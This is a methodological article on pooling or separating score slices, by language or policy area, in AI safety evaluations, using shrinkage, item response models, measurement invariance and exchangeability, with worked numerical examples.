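# Pooling or Separating Evaluation Slices: Differences of Degree and Differences of Kind

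## Evaluation slices and three ways to estimate them

An evaluation of an AI model consists of items, which are test questions or prompts, and a rule for grading the model's responses. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it handles safely. Many evaluators also divide the items by language, subject or type of harm and publish a score for each part, which is called a slice. Statisticians usually call slices domains or subgroups, and call the whole practice "disaggregated evaluation".

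An evaluation with thousands of items may have only a few dozen in some languages, too few for a reliable score. An evaluator can make the score for a small slice more stable by also using results from the other slices, but this risks hiding a slice that really is unusual. Whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on whether the slices differ only in difficulty or test different things.

One reason to report results by language is that a model's safety training can weaken outside English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes evidence of this, particularly for languages with little training text and for prompts that mix languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise in which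 government AI institutes jointly tested two models in ten languages and five categories of harm. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the size of the gap varied with the type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) and, in most languages, strongest against violations of intellectual property.

Policy areas, the topics that a developer's usage rules cover, need the same treatment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports an overall rate of 96.34% harmless responses to single harmful requests, with a margin of 0.16 points, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. That was slightly below the rates of recent Claude models. The overall rate doesn't show where the gap arose, but Anthropic traced it mainly to two areas, illegal substances and disordered eating.

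### Why thin slices are noisy

Suppose a model's true success rate in a slice is p, and an evaluator draws n independent items. The score will differ from p by an amount that depends on which items are drawn. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 25 items and a true rate of 60%, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. Two evaluators who each drew 25 equally good items could easily report 52% and 68% for the same model.

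The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. It is about 5 points at 100 items and 2.5 at 400. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) applied the same formula to random samples of 10 to 500 items per language and found that accuracy began to settle between 250 and 500. The paper treats 250 as sufficient, which seems fair for a rough score, but 250 is too few to measure small gaps between languages. If a model scores near 60% on two languages with 250 items each, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 4.4 points.

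Many real slices are smaller than that. In MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, subjects range from 91 to 1,534 items, with a median of 173, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). Slicing by two attributes at once shrinks the slices faster. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists 29,000 samples for PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual safety benchmark with 17 languages and 14 hazard categories. An even spread would leave about 122 samples for each combination of language and category. The smallest prompt set in the test by Vij and colleagues, on sensitive information, had 12 prompts per language.

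In slices this small, a few responses can determine the main result. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a 24% rate of unsafe responses in Yoruba, which is six responses on a set of 25 prompts. A classifier labelled those responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. One more or one fewer unsafe response would have changed the rate by four percentage points, and the paper warns against relying on any single percentage.

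### Direct estimates and complete pooling

An invented example makes the alternatives concrete. A developer tests how often a model handles harmful requests safely in eight languages, with these results:

| | Prompts | Safe responses | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of seven languages | 200 | 180 | 90% | 2.1 points |
| Eighth language | 20 | 12 | 60% | 11 points |
| All eight together | 1,420 | 1,272 | 89.6% | 0.8 points |

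The direct estimate of a slice is the score on that slice's items alone. For the eighth language it is 60%, with a rough 95% interval of 39% to 81% (1.96 standard errors either way). The interval is wide but excludes 90%.

That interval is rough because the recipe assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and with 20 items they may not. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small evaluations, found that such intervals often miss the true value more than they should, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 12 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%. The difference between the two methods is modest in this case but serious when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 20 responses in a slice are safe, the computed standard error is zero, so the rough interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

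Complete pooling gives every slice the same overall score, here 1,272/1,420 = 89.6%. This score is very stable, but it contains almost no information about the eighth language, whose prompts make up 1.4% of the total. If the model had failed all 20 of them, the pooled score would still have been 88.7%. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) compares direct estimation with complete pooling, calling them "naive" and "pooled". The naive estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the truth over many draws, but in a small group any single draw can be far off. The pooled estimate varies little from draw to draw, but it is biased unless all groups have the same true score.

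### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each slice from its own items and, in part, from the other slices:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × common mean

The common mean is an estimate of the centre around which the slices lie; in the example the overall 89.6% can serve. The shrinkage weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the estimate that comes from the slice's own data:

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

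Here d is the sampling variance, the square of the standard error of the slice's direct estimate. The between-slice variance σ² measures how much true scores differ between slices. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses this weight for AI evaluations, within a model that Fay and Herriot introduced for surveys in 1979.

The weight w on a slice's own score depends on how accurately that score and the common mean each estimate the slice's true score. The slice's own score has error variance d. The common mean has error variance σ², the variance of true scores around it. If the two errors are independent, the mixture has an expected squared error of w²d + (1 − w)²σ², which is smallest when w = σ²/(σ² + d). When the two variances are equal, each estimate gets half the weight.

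The table below shows the weight on a slice's own data when the slice's true score is near 60%, so that d = 0.24/n. The columns give σ rather than σ² because σ is in percentage points.

| Items in the slice | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The value of w increases with the number of items in a slice and with the spread between slices. With σ = 5 points, the common mean counts as much as 0.24/0.0025 = 96 of the slice's own items, which outweighs the 20 items the slice has. With σ = 10 points, it counts as much as only 24. The partially pooled score for the eighth language therefore lies between 60% and 89.6%, depending on the assumed spread.

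For example, the University of Toronto's lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* analyze 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 85 Minnesota counties. Each county has between 1 and 116 measurements. Lac Qui Parle county has two, with an average of 2.60 on a logarithmic scale, against a common mean of 1.31. The fitted model puts the variance between counties at 0.096 and the variance of single readings within a county at 0.637. With two readings, d = 0.637/2 = 0.318 and w = 0.096/(0.096 + 0.318) = 0.23, so the county's estimate falls from 2.60 to 1.61. Anoka county has 52 readings, so its w is 0.89 and its estimate barely changes.

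The other two methods are limiting cases of this one. If σ² is zero, w is zero and every slice gets the common mean, which is complete pooling. As σ² grows without limit, w approaches 1 and each slice keeps its direct estimate. The lecture notes recommend estimating σ² from the data rather than choosing either extreme by hand, which is sound advice for 85 counties. Eight languages provide much less information about how much languages in general differ, so the estimate of σ² will be less reliable.

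### Joint estimation and separate reporting

An evaluator can estimate slices jointly and still report a result for each one, though people often treat these two decisions as one. Kawano and colleagues took a sample of 932 questions from five benchmarks, which left about 27 for each of 34 task types. They used data from each task type to help estimate the others, and still reported an accuracy for every type.

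This confusion has practical consequences. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients in which only six are Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators commonly drop groups of that size or merge them into "other". The small sample is an estimation problem, but when evaluators respond by no longer reporting on the group, any harm to it goes unseen.

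*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a rate for each language from that language's prompts alone, but bases its main claim on a statistical test of the pooled data. Developers with more data can more safely report each slice directly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists each language's score as a percentage of the same model's English score. For Claude Opus 5.5, these percentages range from 99.3% in Spanish to 98.3% in Swahili.

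An evaluator can also estimate some slices jointly and others separately. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) groups a model's tasks into domains and subdomains. It shares information among subdomains of the same domain and treats the domains as independent. An evaluator could likewise pool dialects of one language and estimate unrelated languages separately.

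An evaluator who estimates slices jointly and reports them separately should also publish the direct estimates and item counts. A table of eight partially pooled scores looks the same as a table of eight direct ones, so a reader who sees 85% beside a language will assume the model scored 85% on that language's items.

### The logit and the simplest item response model

The formula works poorly with percentages near 0 and 100. The slice with 20 safe responses out of 20 has a computed d of zero, so the formula gives w = 1 and leaves its score at 100%, although 20 prompts are no better evidence there than in any other slice. Kawano and colleagues also note that the bell-curve approximation behind the formula is weakest in the smallest slices, which borrow the most.

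Statisticians often use the logit for this reason. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the logit is their natural logarithm. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 60% has 0.41 and 90% has 2.20. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so equal steps in logits cover different numbers of percentage points depending on where they start. The drop from 90% to 60% is 1.79 logits. A drop of 1.79 logits also takes 99% to about 94%, and 50% to about 14%.

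Partial pooling also works on the logit scale. The Toronto notes use it this way for a basketball player's free throws, with simulated data from 23 games. The average game is estimated at a logit of −0.77, or 32%, and the spread between games is 0.79. Two spreads below the average is 9% and two above is 69%, so equal distances in logits are unequal in percentages.

The logit is also the natural scale for item response models, which explain each answer by the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, uses one number for each:

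logit of the probability of success = ability − difficulty

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. An AI model with ability 2.2 succeeds 90% of the time on items of difficulty 0 and 60% on items of difficulty 1.8. In a safety test, "ability" means the model's tendency to respond safely, and "difficulty" means how hard a prompt makes it to do so.

The prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change it. To rank items by difficulty, researchers need many test-takers who answered the same items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 102 AI models on a mathematics test with 250 items in each of 11 languages, and of 103 on a knowledge test with 400 items in each of seven. The eight-language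 example has only one model and one set of answers, so the 12 safe responses out of 20 could equally mean that the model is less safe in the eighth language or that those 20 prompts happen to be harder.

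## What makes a difference one of degree or of kind

The Rasch model has no term for the slice an item belongs to. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use a formula that has such terms. With "slice" in place of "language", it is:

P(success) = logistic(α_i [(θ_j + δ_js) − (β_i + γ_s + τ_is)])

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns a logit back into a probability. The letters j, i and s stand for the model, the item and the slice.

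| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | the overall ability of model j |
| δ_js | how far model j's ability in slice s departs from its overall ability |
| β_i | the difficulty of item i in a reference slice |
| γ_s | the difficulty that slice s adds to every item |
| τ_is | the further difficulty that slice s adds to item i alone |
| α_i | discrimination: how sharply success on item i rises with ability |

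Zhang and colleagues fitted this formula to 61 model configurations in ten languages, counting a safe refusal as a success. They set γ, τ and δ to zero for English, so the values for every other language are differences from English. If every α is 1 and every slice term is zero, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

Two slices differ in degree when only γ differs between them, so one is harder by the same number of logits on every item. They differ in kind when no single shift describes the difference, because τ is large for some items, discrimination changes, or one slice draws on a second ability.

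A large τ often has a mundane cause, such as a mistranslation. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt about hot-wiring a car was translated as one about warming a car. The translated item was a different request, regardless of the language's general difficulty. Psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder or easier in one slice than the slice's overall difficulty predicts, for test-takers of equal ability.

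Discrimination determines how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. If discrimination is near zero in some slice, weak models succeed there about as often as strong ones. The formula above gives each item one α for all slices, so an evaluator who suspects that discrimination differs between slices has to let α vary by slice too.

A δ that varies from model to model indicates a second ability. One model's scores alone aren't enough to separate δ from γ, because δ moves every item by the same amount for that model. When δ varies widely across many models, the models that do best elsewhere aren't the ones that do best in this slice. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude and GPT models tended to be less safe outside English than in it, while Grok and DeepSeek models tended to be safer, so no single shift per language could fit all of them.

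### Equal averages can hide a difference of kind

The table gives a model's chance of success on each of four items in a reference slice and in three harder slices. The model has ability 1, and the items have difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with discrimination 1.

| Item difficulty | Reference slice | Uniform shift | Halved discrimination | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 58.3% | 11.9% |
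| 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 45.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 23.8% | 73.1% |
| Average | 59.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

The uniform shift sets γ to 1 and changes nothing else, so it is a pure difference of degree. The next column halves every α and sets γ to 1.33, a value chosen to produce the same average. The last column assigns the probabilities from the uniform shift to the items in reverse order.

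The three harder slices look alike if we compare only their averages, but they differ in how those averages respond to a change in the items or the model. If an evaluator replaces the easiest item with a second item of difficulty 2 that behaves in each slice like the existing one, the average falls to 25% after the uniform shift but rises to 56% in the reversed slice. If the evaluator instead keeps the original items and tests a better model, with ability 2, the average is 59.5% after the uniform shift but only 52.0% with halved discrimination, so the same improvement in ability looks much smaller there.

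*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this from personality testing. Human averages on a five-point scale often lie near the midpoint; in one reference sample, they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across traits. Personality questionnaires score some items in reverse, so a language model that picks the same option every time can also end up near the midpoint. Its average then looks human, although its answers reflect no personality trait.

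### How much item-level movement is a lot

In the reversed slice, with γ at 1, the values of τ are 3, 1, −1 and −3. An evaluator could describe the same slice differently by adding 3 to every τ and subtracting 3 from γ, which leaves every probability unchanged. Then γ is −2 and the values of τ are 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the slice appears easier than the reference slice, apart from three anomalous items.

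Researchers therefore need a convention. They can require τ to average zero, or choose anchor items and assume that any general shift is the only difference in their difficulty between the two slices. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts and held τ close to zero for them. For the remaining prompts, they used a statistical prior that pulls most values of τ towards zero unless the data support values further from zero. This is reasonable, but it builds in an expectation that most of the difference between languages is one of degree.

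A prompt's τ also depends on the choice of reference slice. Zhang and colleagues refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference and compared the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ. On average, two lists shared 38% of the prompts that appeared on either one. That is well above the roughly 2% expected by chance, but low enough that a single prompt's τ should not be treated as a fixed property of that prompt.

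Moving a constant between γ and τ doesn't affect the spread of τ within a slice, so the spread measures a difference in kind better than any individual value does. Its size matters relative to the spread of the item difficulties themselves. Suppose an item's difficulty in each slice is the sum of a part that all slices share and an independent part specific to that slice. The correlation between item difficulties in two slices is then the shared variance divided by the total variance. If the shared part has four times the variance of the slice's own part, the correlation is 0.8, and the order of the items mostly survives. If the two parts have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5.

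Real translated tests seem nearer to 0.5. On the mathematics test in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the rank correlation of item difficulties between two languages averaged 0.50, but it was 0.72 for German and Russian and only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Noise in the estimates also lowers these correlations, so the language-specific part is probably somewhat smaller than they imply. The average correlation for item discrimination was only about 0.10.

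The same paper also compared individual items with their English versions. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the items tested in mathematics and 31.8% of those tested on the knowledge test had shifted significantly. Across both tests, the average shift was equivalent to a change of roughly 22 percentage points in the success rate on an item. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might show smaller shifts. Still, pure differences of degree seem to be rare among translated versions of a test.

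Degree and kind are therefore the ends of a range. *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) takes a similar position on groupings such as psychiatric diagnoses. It calls a grouping category-like if its members are alike and it differs qualitatively from other groupings, and dimension-like if its members vary and it differs from the others only in quantity. A language slice can easily have some of both, since most of its prompts may follow a common shift while a minority don't.

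### Measurement invariance

Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone evaluated language models, because a questionnaire may not work in the same way for men and women, or in two countries. Their central concept is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

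Here x is the set of answers, w is the ability or trait behind them, v is the group, and F is the distribution of the answers. The equation holds if the group adds no information about the answers once w is known. Meredith lists three ways it can fail: the answers may depend directly on the group, the relation between ability and answers may take a different form in each group, or the form may be the same with different parameters. He calls the last structural bias, and a nonzero τ in the response formula is an example.

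Meredith uses v to describe people, but the same models usually take every slice of an AI evaluation, so here v describes a version of the test. The concept still applies. Wu, Li and Zumbo write about comparisons between countries, but they extend their advice to any groups of respondents, including the same respondents at different times.

Whether a uniform shift breaks invariance depends on what w stands for. If w is the model's overall ability θ, a slice with γ = 1 breaks invariance, because two equally able models would have different chances of success in the two slices. If w is the model's effective level in the slice, θ + δ − γ, the shift is already part of w, and invariance holds as long as τ is zero and discrimination is the same everywhere. We can therefore say more exactly that slices differ in degree when one constant per slice is enough to restore invariance, and in kind when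 no constant can.

Full invariance is a demanding condition, so researchers usually test a series of levels, each stricter than the last. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* describes four of them for a depression questionnaire. They correspond to the response formula as follows:

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | In the response formula |
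|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items go with which underlying trait | no slice needs a second ability |
| Metric | also how strongly each item depends on the trait | α is the same in every slice |
| Strong (scalar) | also each item's threshold | τ is zero, with any uniform shift counted as part of the ability level |
| Strict | also the leftover variance of each item | nothing further for right-or-wrong answers |

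An item's threshold is the level of the trait at which a person's answer tends to switch. *Does measurement invariance hold for the official Mexican multidimensional poverty measure?* explains that when thresholds differ, people who are equally deprived but live in different states differ systematically on a particular item. A state's average could then look worse because of how one item works there.

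*An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* uses "weak" as another name for the metric level, which is different from Meredith's "weak measurement invariance". Under Meredith's definition, the answers of people with the same w have the same averages, variances and covariances in every group, but other features of their distribution may differ. For right-or-wrong answers that are independent of one another once ability is known, his weak form guarantees the full one.

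The levels matter because they permit different comparisons. *The assessment of psychopathology among traumatized refugees*, which tested two questionnaires in five linguistic groups, treats differences between group averages as meaningful only if strong invariance holds. An evaluator comparing language slices therefore can't read a lower average as lower ability until item difficulties match across languages, though not all of them have to match. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China and discuss partial as well as full invariance as a basis for a common scale. With partial invariance, some items keep the same parameters across groups and the others are free to differ.

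Meredith also warns that a test that is invariant between men and women may no longer be invariant once researchers divide each sex by age. Similarly, a safety test that works the same way in ten languages may not work the same way across combinations of language and policy area.

The other warning comes from his own data, the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. When he merged the two groups and looked for the abilities behind the scores, three abilities didn't fit the data well and four did, but he could make sense of the fourth only because he knew it represented the difference between the sexes. An evaluator who merges slices that differ in kind might likewise mistake the difference between two slices for an ability.

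### Four meanings of "different in kind"

People who object to pooling a slice often say it is different in kind, which can mean several things. Some of these meanings give reasons to estimate the slice differently, and others give reasons only to report it separately.

A very large gap between slices can still be a difference of degree, though people who call a difference one of kind often mean its size. A shift of 3 logits lowers a success rate from 90% to 31%, but if every item shifts by the same 3 logits, the difference is one of degree, and the evaluator can use results from other slices to predict which items will fail. Size does affect estimation, because the common mean is a poor guess for a slice that lies far from the rest, and one such slice also raises the estimate of σ² for all of them.

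A different pattern of failures is a difference of kind in the sense defined above, with a large τ or a changed α. Partial pooling of slice averages doesn't use information about individual items, so it can reduce error even for slices whose patterns have nothing in common. In the worked example, 40.5% is exactly the right average for all three harder slices. Different patterns cause problems when the evaluator uses item difficulties from one slice to fill gaps in another, or applies the result to a different mix of items. The published results should also include the pattern, since developers need to know where the failures are to fix them.

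A claim that the slice tests a different capability is stronger, and it affects both decisions. How much one slice can contribute to the estimate for another depends on how closely the two abilities correlate across models. MMLU, the knowledge test, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, and Sühr and colleagues point out that a simple average can favour a model that is good at law even if it is much worse at chemistry. They find it absurd to say that training a model on legal questions would raise its general intelligence. Such training would also weaken the case for using that model's law score to estimate its chemistry score, even if the two scores had correlated in every earlier model.

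Finally, by a difference of kind, people may mean that failure in the slice has different consequences or falls under a different law. A 2% rate of unsafe answers is far more worrying for prompts about nerve agents than for prompts about pirated films. Nothing in the response formula corresponds to this, though, because the harm an answer could do doesn't affect how closely results on the two topics are related. The difference in harm is a good reason to report nerve agents separately and to write more prompts about them. It also affects which estimation errors a developer can accept.

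The exception is a law that changes the grading, so that the same answer counts as safe in one country and unsafe in another. Such a law changes the items themselves, and the difference will show up as τ like any other.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model fails every item in some language because it can't read the script. A uniform shift of 10 logits would fit these results very well, since it lowers the chance of success on even the easiest item in the worked example to 0.03%. Judged by the scores alone, this would be a difference of degree, which seems wrong.

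A column of zeros contains no information about which items are harder, so an evaluator needs other evidence, such as results from other models or from the same items transliterated into a script that the model can read. If the difference were one of degree, models with enough extra ability would begin to succeed, starting with the easiest items. If the obstacle is the script, skill at arithmetic won't help a model that can't read the question. Reading is then a second ability, so the difference is one of kind. Adding a term for reading to the formula would describe this poorly, because strength in arithmetic could then make up for not being able to read.

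The same failure is harder to see on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options will score about 25%, and the difference between that and 60% on another slice looks like an ordinary gap. The three-parameter model in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* accounts for this with a floor for each item, the success rate expected from a model with almost no ability. A score at the floor is no more informative than a score of zero on an open-ended test.

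**Answers that look safe because the model didn't understand.** Here weakness in the second ability, comprehension, raises the score. Suppose a model misunderstands 20 of 100 harmful prompts and gives harmless, irrelevant replies, which the grader counts as safe. It understands the other 80 and handles 65 safely. The model scores 85% on the slice, but only 81% on the prompts it understood. If its command of the language improves, its score may well fall. The formula would treat the slice as a little easier than it is, but part of the score measures comprehension, so this too is a difference of kind.

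Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained why the Grok models complied with harmful requests more often in English than in languages with little training text. They used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to separate genuine responses from those that reflected incomprehension. Only 2.2% reflected incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 1%. English remained 6 to 9 points worse than the low-resource languages. This is fairly good evidence that incomprehension doesn't explain the pattern in those models, though it depends on how accurately the small model sorted the responses. A weaker model in a rarer language could easily have a higher rate of incomprehension, so the check is worth repeating wherever a low-resource language looks surprisingly safe.

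**A small gap that crosses a threshold.** Suppose a developer releases a model in a language only if at least 95% of its responses in that language are safe. With 400 prompts per language, the model scores 95.5% in one language and 94.5% in another. The gap is four prompts, or about 0.2 logits, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the gap is real and about the same on every item, it is a difference of degree, even though it determines which language the model is released in. Lowering the threshold to 94% would change the decision but not the slices.

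So the threshold is not a reason to avoid pooling the slices, but pooling can change the decision. If the common mean is 95.7% and the shrinkage weight is 0.5, the lower score rises from 94.5% to 95.1% and the language passes. The developer should therefore decide whether the rule applies to the raw or the pooled estimate before seeing any results.

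## When slices are exchangeable

Partial pooling pulls a small slice's score towards the mean of the other slices, so an evaluator who uses it needs a reason to think the others are relevant. The usual reason is that the evaluator judges the slices to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would change nothing the evaluator knew about them before seeing any results.

Bruno de Finetti studied exchangeability at length in *La prévision* (1937). Lindley and Novick, in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979), define it for a set of "units", such as patients. The units are exchangeable in a quantity X if the joint probability distribution p(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) stays the same under every permutation of the units. Suppose the units are languages, X is the true score, and an evaluator gives a 10% chance to a score above 90% in Thai and below 70% in Greek. If the languages are exchangeable,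 the evaluator must also give a 10% chance to a score above 90% in Greek and below 70% in Thai.

Probability here means a number that a person attaches to an event, so two evaluators can disagree about exchangeability without either making a mistake. Someone who receives eight result files, one per language, labelled A to H can treat the languages as exchangeable, while a colleague who knows that file H is Yoruba may not. The judgement also depends on the quantity being compared, since two policy areas might be exchangeable in their share of safe responses but not in the length of their prompts.

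Slices can be exchangeable even when their true scores differ. In *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial based on distributional discrepancy*, Zheng and Wason (2019) discuss trials that test one drug in several groups of patients. They explain that the benefit may differ between exchangeable groups, as long as nothing known beforehand suggests which groups will benefit more. Similarly, two slices with true scores of 40% and 95% can be exchangeable if the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect either one to score higher.

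Exchangeable slices are usually not independent. Suppose each true score is a common mean plus an independent deviation with variance σ², and the evaluator's uncertainty about the common mean has variance τ². The correlation between two true scores is then τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ is 10 points and σ is 5 points, the correlation is 0.8, so a high score in one slice raises the evaluator's expectations for the rest. If the evaluator knows the common mean and σ, the scores are independent and one slice provides no information about another.

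Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, compared shrinking estimates towards the groups' own mean with shrinking them towards a fixed value that equalled the true centre. They proved that using the groups' own mean gives a lower average error unless the true values are almost uncorrelated. For a large number k of groups, the two methods do equally well at a correlation of about 1/(k − 1), or 0.025 for 41 groups.

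### The argument for pooling and its premises

The argument for partial pooling starts from the premise that nothing known beforehand distinguishes the slices, so their true scores are exchangeable. Exchangeable scores can be modelled as independent draws from a common distribution with unknown mean and spread. Results from any slice therefore help to estimate that distribution, which in turn helps to estimate every other slice's true score.

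The standard example comes from Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981). Eight schools ran randomized experiments on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, and Rubin used all eight results to improve the estimate for each school. According to RDocumentation's description of the data, each school considered its own programme very successful, but there was no prior reason to think that any one was more effective than another, or that some were more similar to each other than to the rest. This made it seem reasonable to treat the schools as exchangeable. Both conditions matter, because an evaluator who can't rank eight languages but knows that three are closely related can't treat all eight as exchangeable.

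De Finetti's theorem supports the second premise. If a sequence of exchangeable quantities could continue forever, the distribution of any n of them has the form

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | φ) × … × p(xₙ | φ) dP(φ)

Here φ stands for the unknown features of the common distribution, such as its mean and spread, and P describes the evaluator's uncertainty about them. Once φ is fixed, the draws are independent.

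De Finetti's theorem can fail for a fixed number of slices. Suppose an evaluator ranks a model's results in two languages and has no idea which will come first. The ranks are exchangeable, but they are negatively correlated, because if one language is first, the other must be second. Independent draws from a common distribution with unknown parameters φ can't produce this, because uncertainty about φ can only make the draws positively correlated or leave them uncorrelated.

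Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) bounds the error in the second premise. If k quantities belong to a larger exchangeable set of n, their distribution lies within k(k − 1)/n of a mixture of independent draws. For eight languages out of 5,600, the bound is 0.01, which is negligible. For eight out of eight, it is 7, which is uninformative because the distance can never be that large.

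The premise is therefore easier to defend for languages than for policy areas. The languages in an evaluation are a few of the thousands that people speak, although developers rarely pick them arbitrarily. A developer with 16 policy areas may test all of them, in which case they are not part of a larger set. The developer can still assume a common distribution, but exchangeability alone no longer justifies that assumption.

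Having few slices also makes the estimates of the common mean and σ² less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens partial pooling when every slice has the same number of items. If the common mean and σ² were known, partial pooling would reduce the expected squared error of the direct estimates by a fraction 1 − w. When both are estimated from k slices, with k at least five, the reduction is (1 − w)(k − 3)/k. For w = 0.5, the reduction is 50% if both are known, 31% if they are estimated from eight slices, and 20% if they are estimated from five.

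### What evaluators already know

In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when records showed they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a Thanksgiving themed post* (2022) quotes him and suggests that he was treating exchangeability as a substantive concept. Wide differences alone are not an objection to exchangeability, because they only make σ² large and the pooling weak. The records are a better objection if they show which schools do well.

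Evaluators of AI models have records of this sort for languages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters. It used 15 benchmarks, nine for understanding and knowledge and six for reasoning, in 63 languages. For each benchmark, it measured how far the models' results agreed on which languages were easiest, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75.

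The order also followed the amount of data available in each language. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the languages into five tiers by their resources for language technology, and the average score rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. An evaluator who knows this can't treat a language from the lowest tier and one from the highest as exchangeable.

Even the number of items in a slice can be evidence about how well the model does on it. Prompts in a language are often scarce for the same reasons that training text is, so a small count suggests that the model may do worse in that language. The small slices, whose estimates would improve most from pooling, are therefore often the least exchangeable with the others.

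### Exchangeability given known features

When an evaluator knows of differences between slices, the usual approach is to condition on them. Lindley and Novick call units exchangeable in X, given Y, if permuting units with the same value of Y leaves the joint distribution of X unchanged. For example, languages might not be exchangeable overall, but those with the same script and a similar amount of training text might be.

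Lindley and Novick illustrate the point with 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Recovery was 50% with the treatment and 40% without it, yet the treated patients' recovery rate was 10 points lower among men and 10 points lower among women. Men recovered more often than women and mostly received the treatment, which made it look effective. A new female patient is exchangeable with the women in the data, so a doctor should use their recovery rates to advise her.

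For slices, conditioning usually means replacing the common mean in the partial pooling formula with a prediction from known features. The variance σ² then measures how far true scores lie from their predictions. Suppose the developer in the eight-language example expects, based on earlier evaluations, a score of 75% in languages with as little training text as the eighth. If σ is 5 points, w is 0.17 and the estimate for the eighth language is 72%. Shrinking its score of 60% towards the overall mean of 89.6% instead gives 84%.

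*DEPART* measures how much of the variation in scores between languages can be predicted from features of those languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues first modelled each score as the sum of a benchmark effect, a language effect, a model effect and noise. They then added language features, including script, language family, resource tier and grammatical distance from English, and recorded how much the spread of the language effects shrank.

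| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical language deviation, no features | 7.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Typical language deviation, with features | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of between-language variance explained | 79% | 92% |
| 90% interval for that share | 57% to 93% | 73% to 99% |

The intervals are wide because the regression has many script and family terms for about 60 languages. The paper is inconsistent about which features produce these shares. Its results section attributes them only to features of the languages, which an evaluator can look up without running the model, but its discussion also includes the similarity between the model's internal representations of each language and of English. That similarity was the strongest single predictor in the fuller regression, where an increase of one standard deviation went with 6.5 more points on understanding and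 9.4 more on reasoning.

In a separate check that is more directly useful to an evaluator with a thin slice, Uppadhyay and colleagues used a different method, based on decision trees, to predict scores in languages left out of the fitting. The predictions came within about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. Near a true score of 60%, those errors are about as large as the standard errors from 150 and 50 items, so the predictions are worth having for a slice of 20 items.

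### What the features leave out

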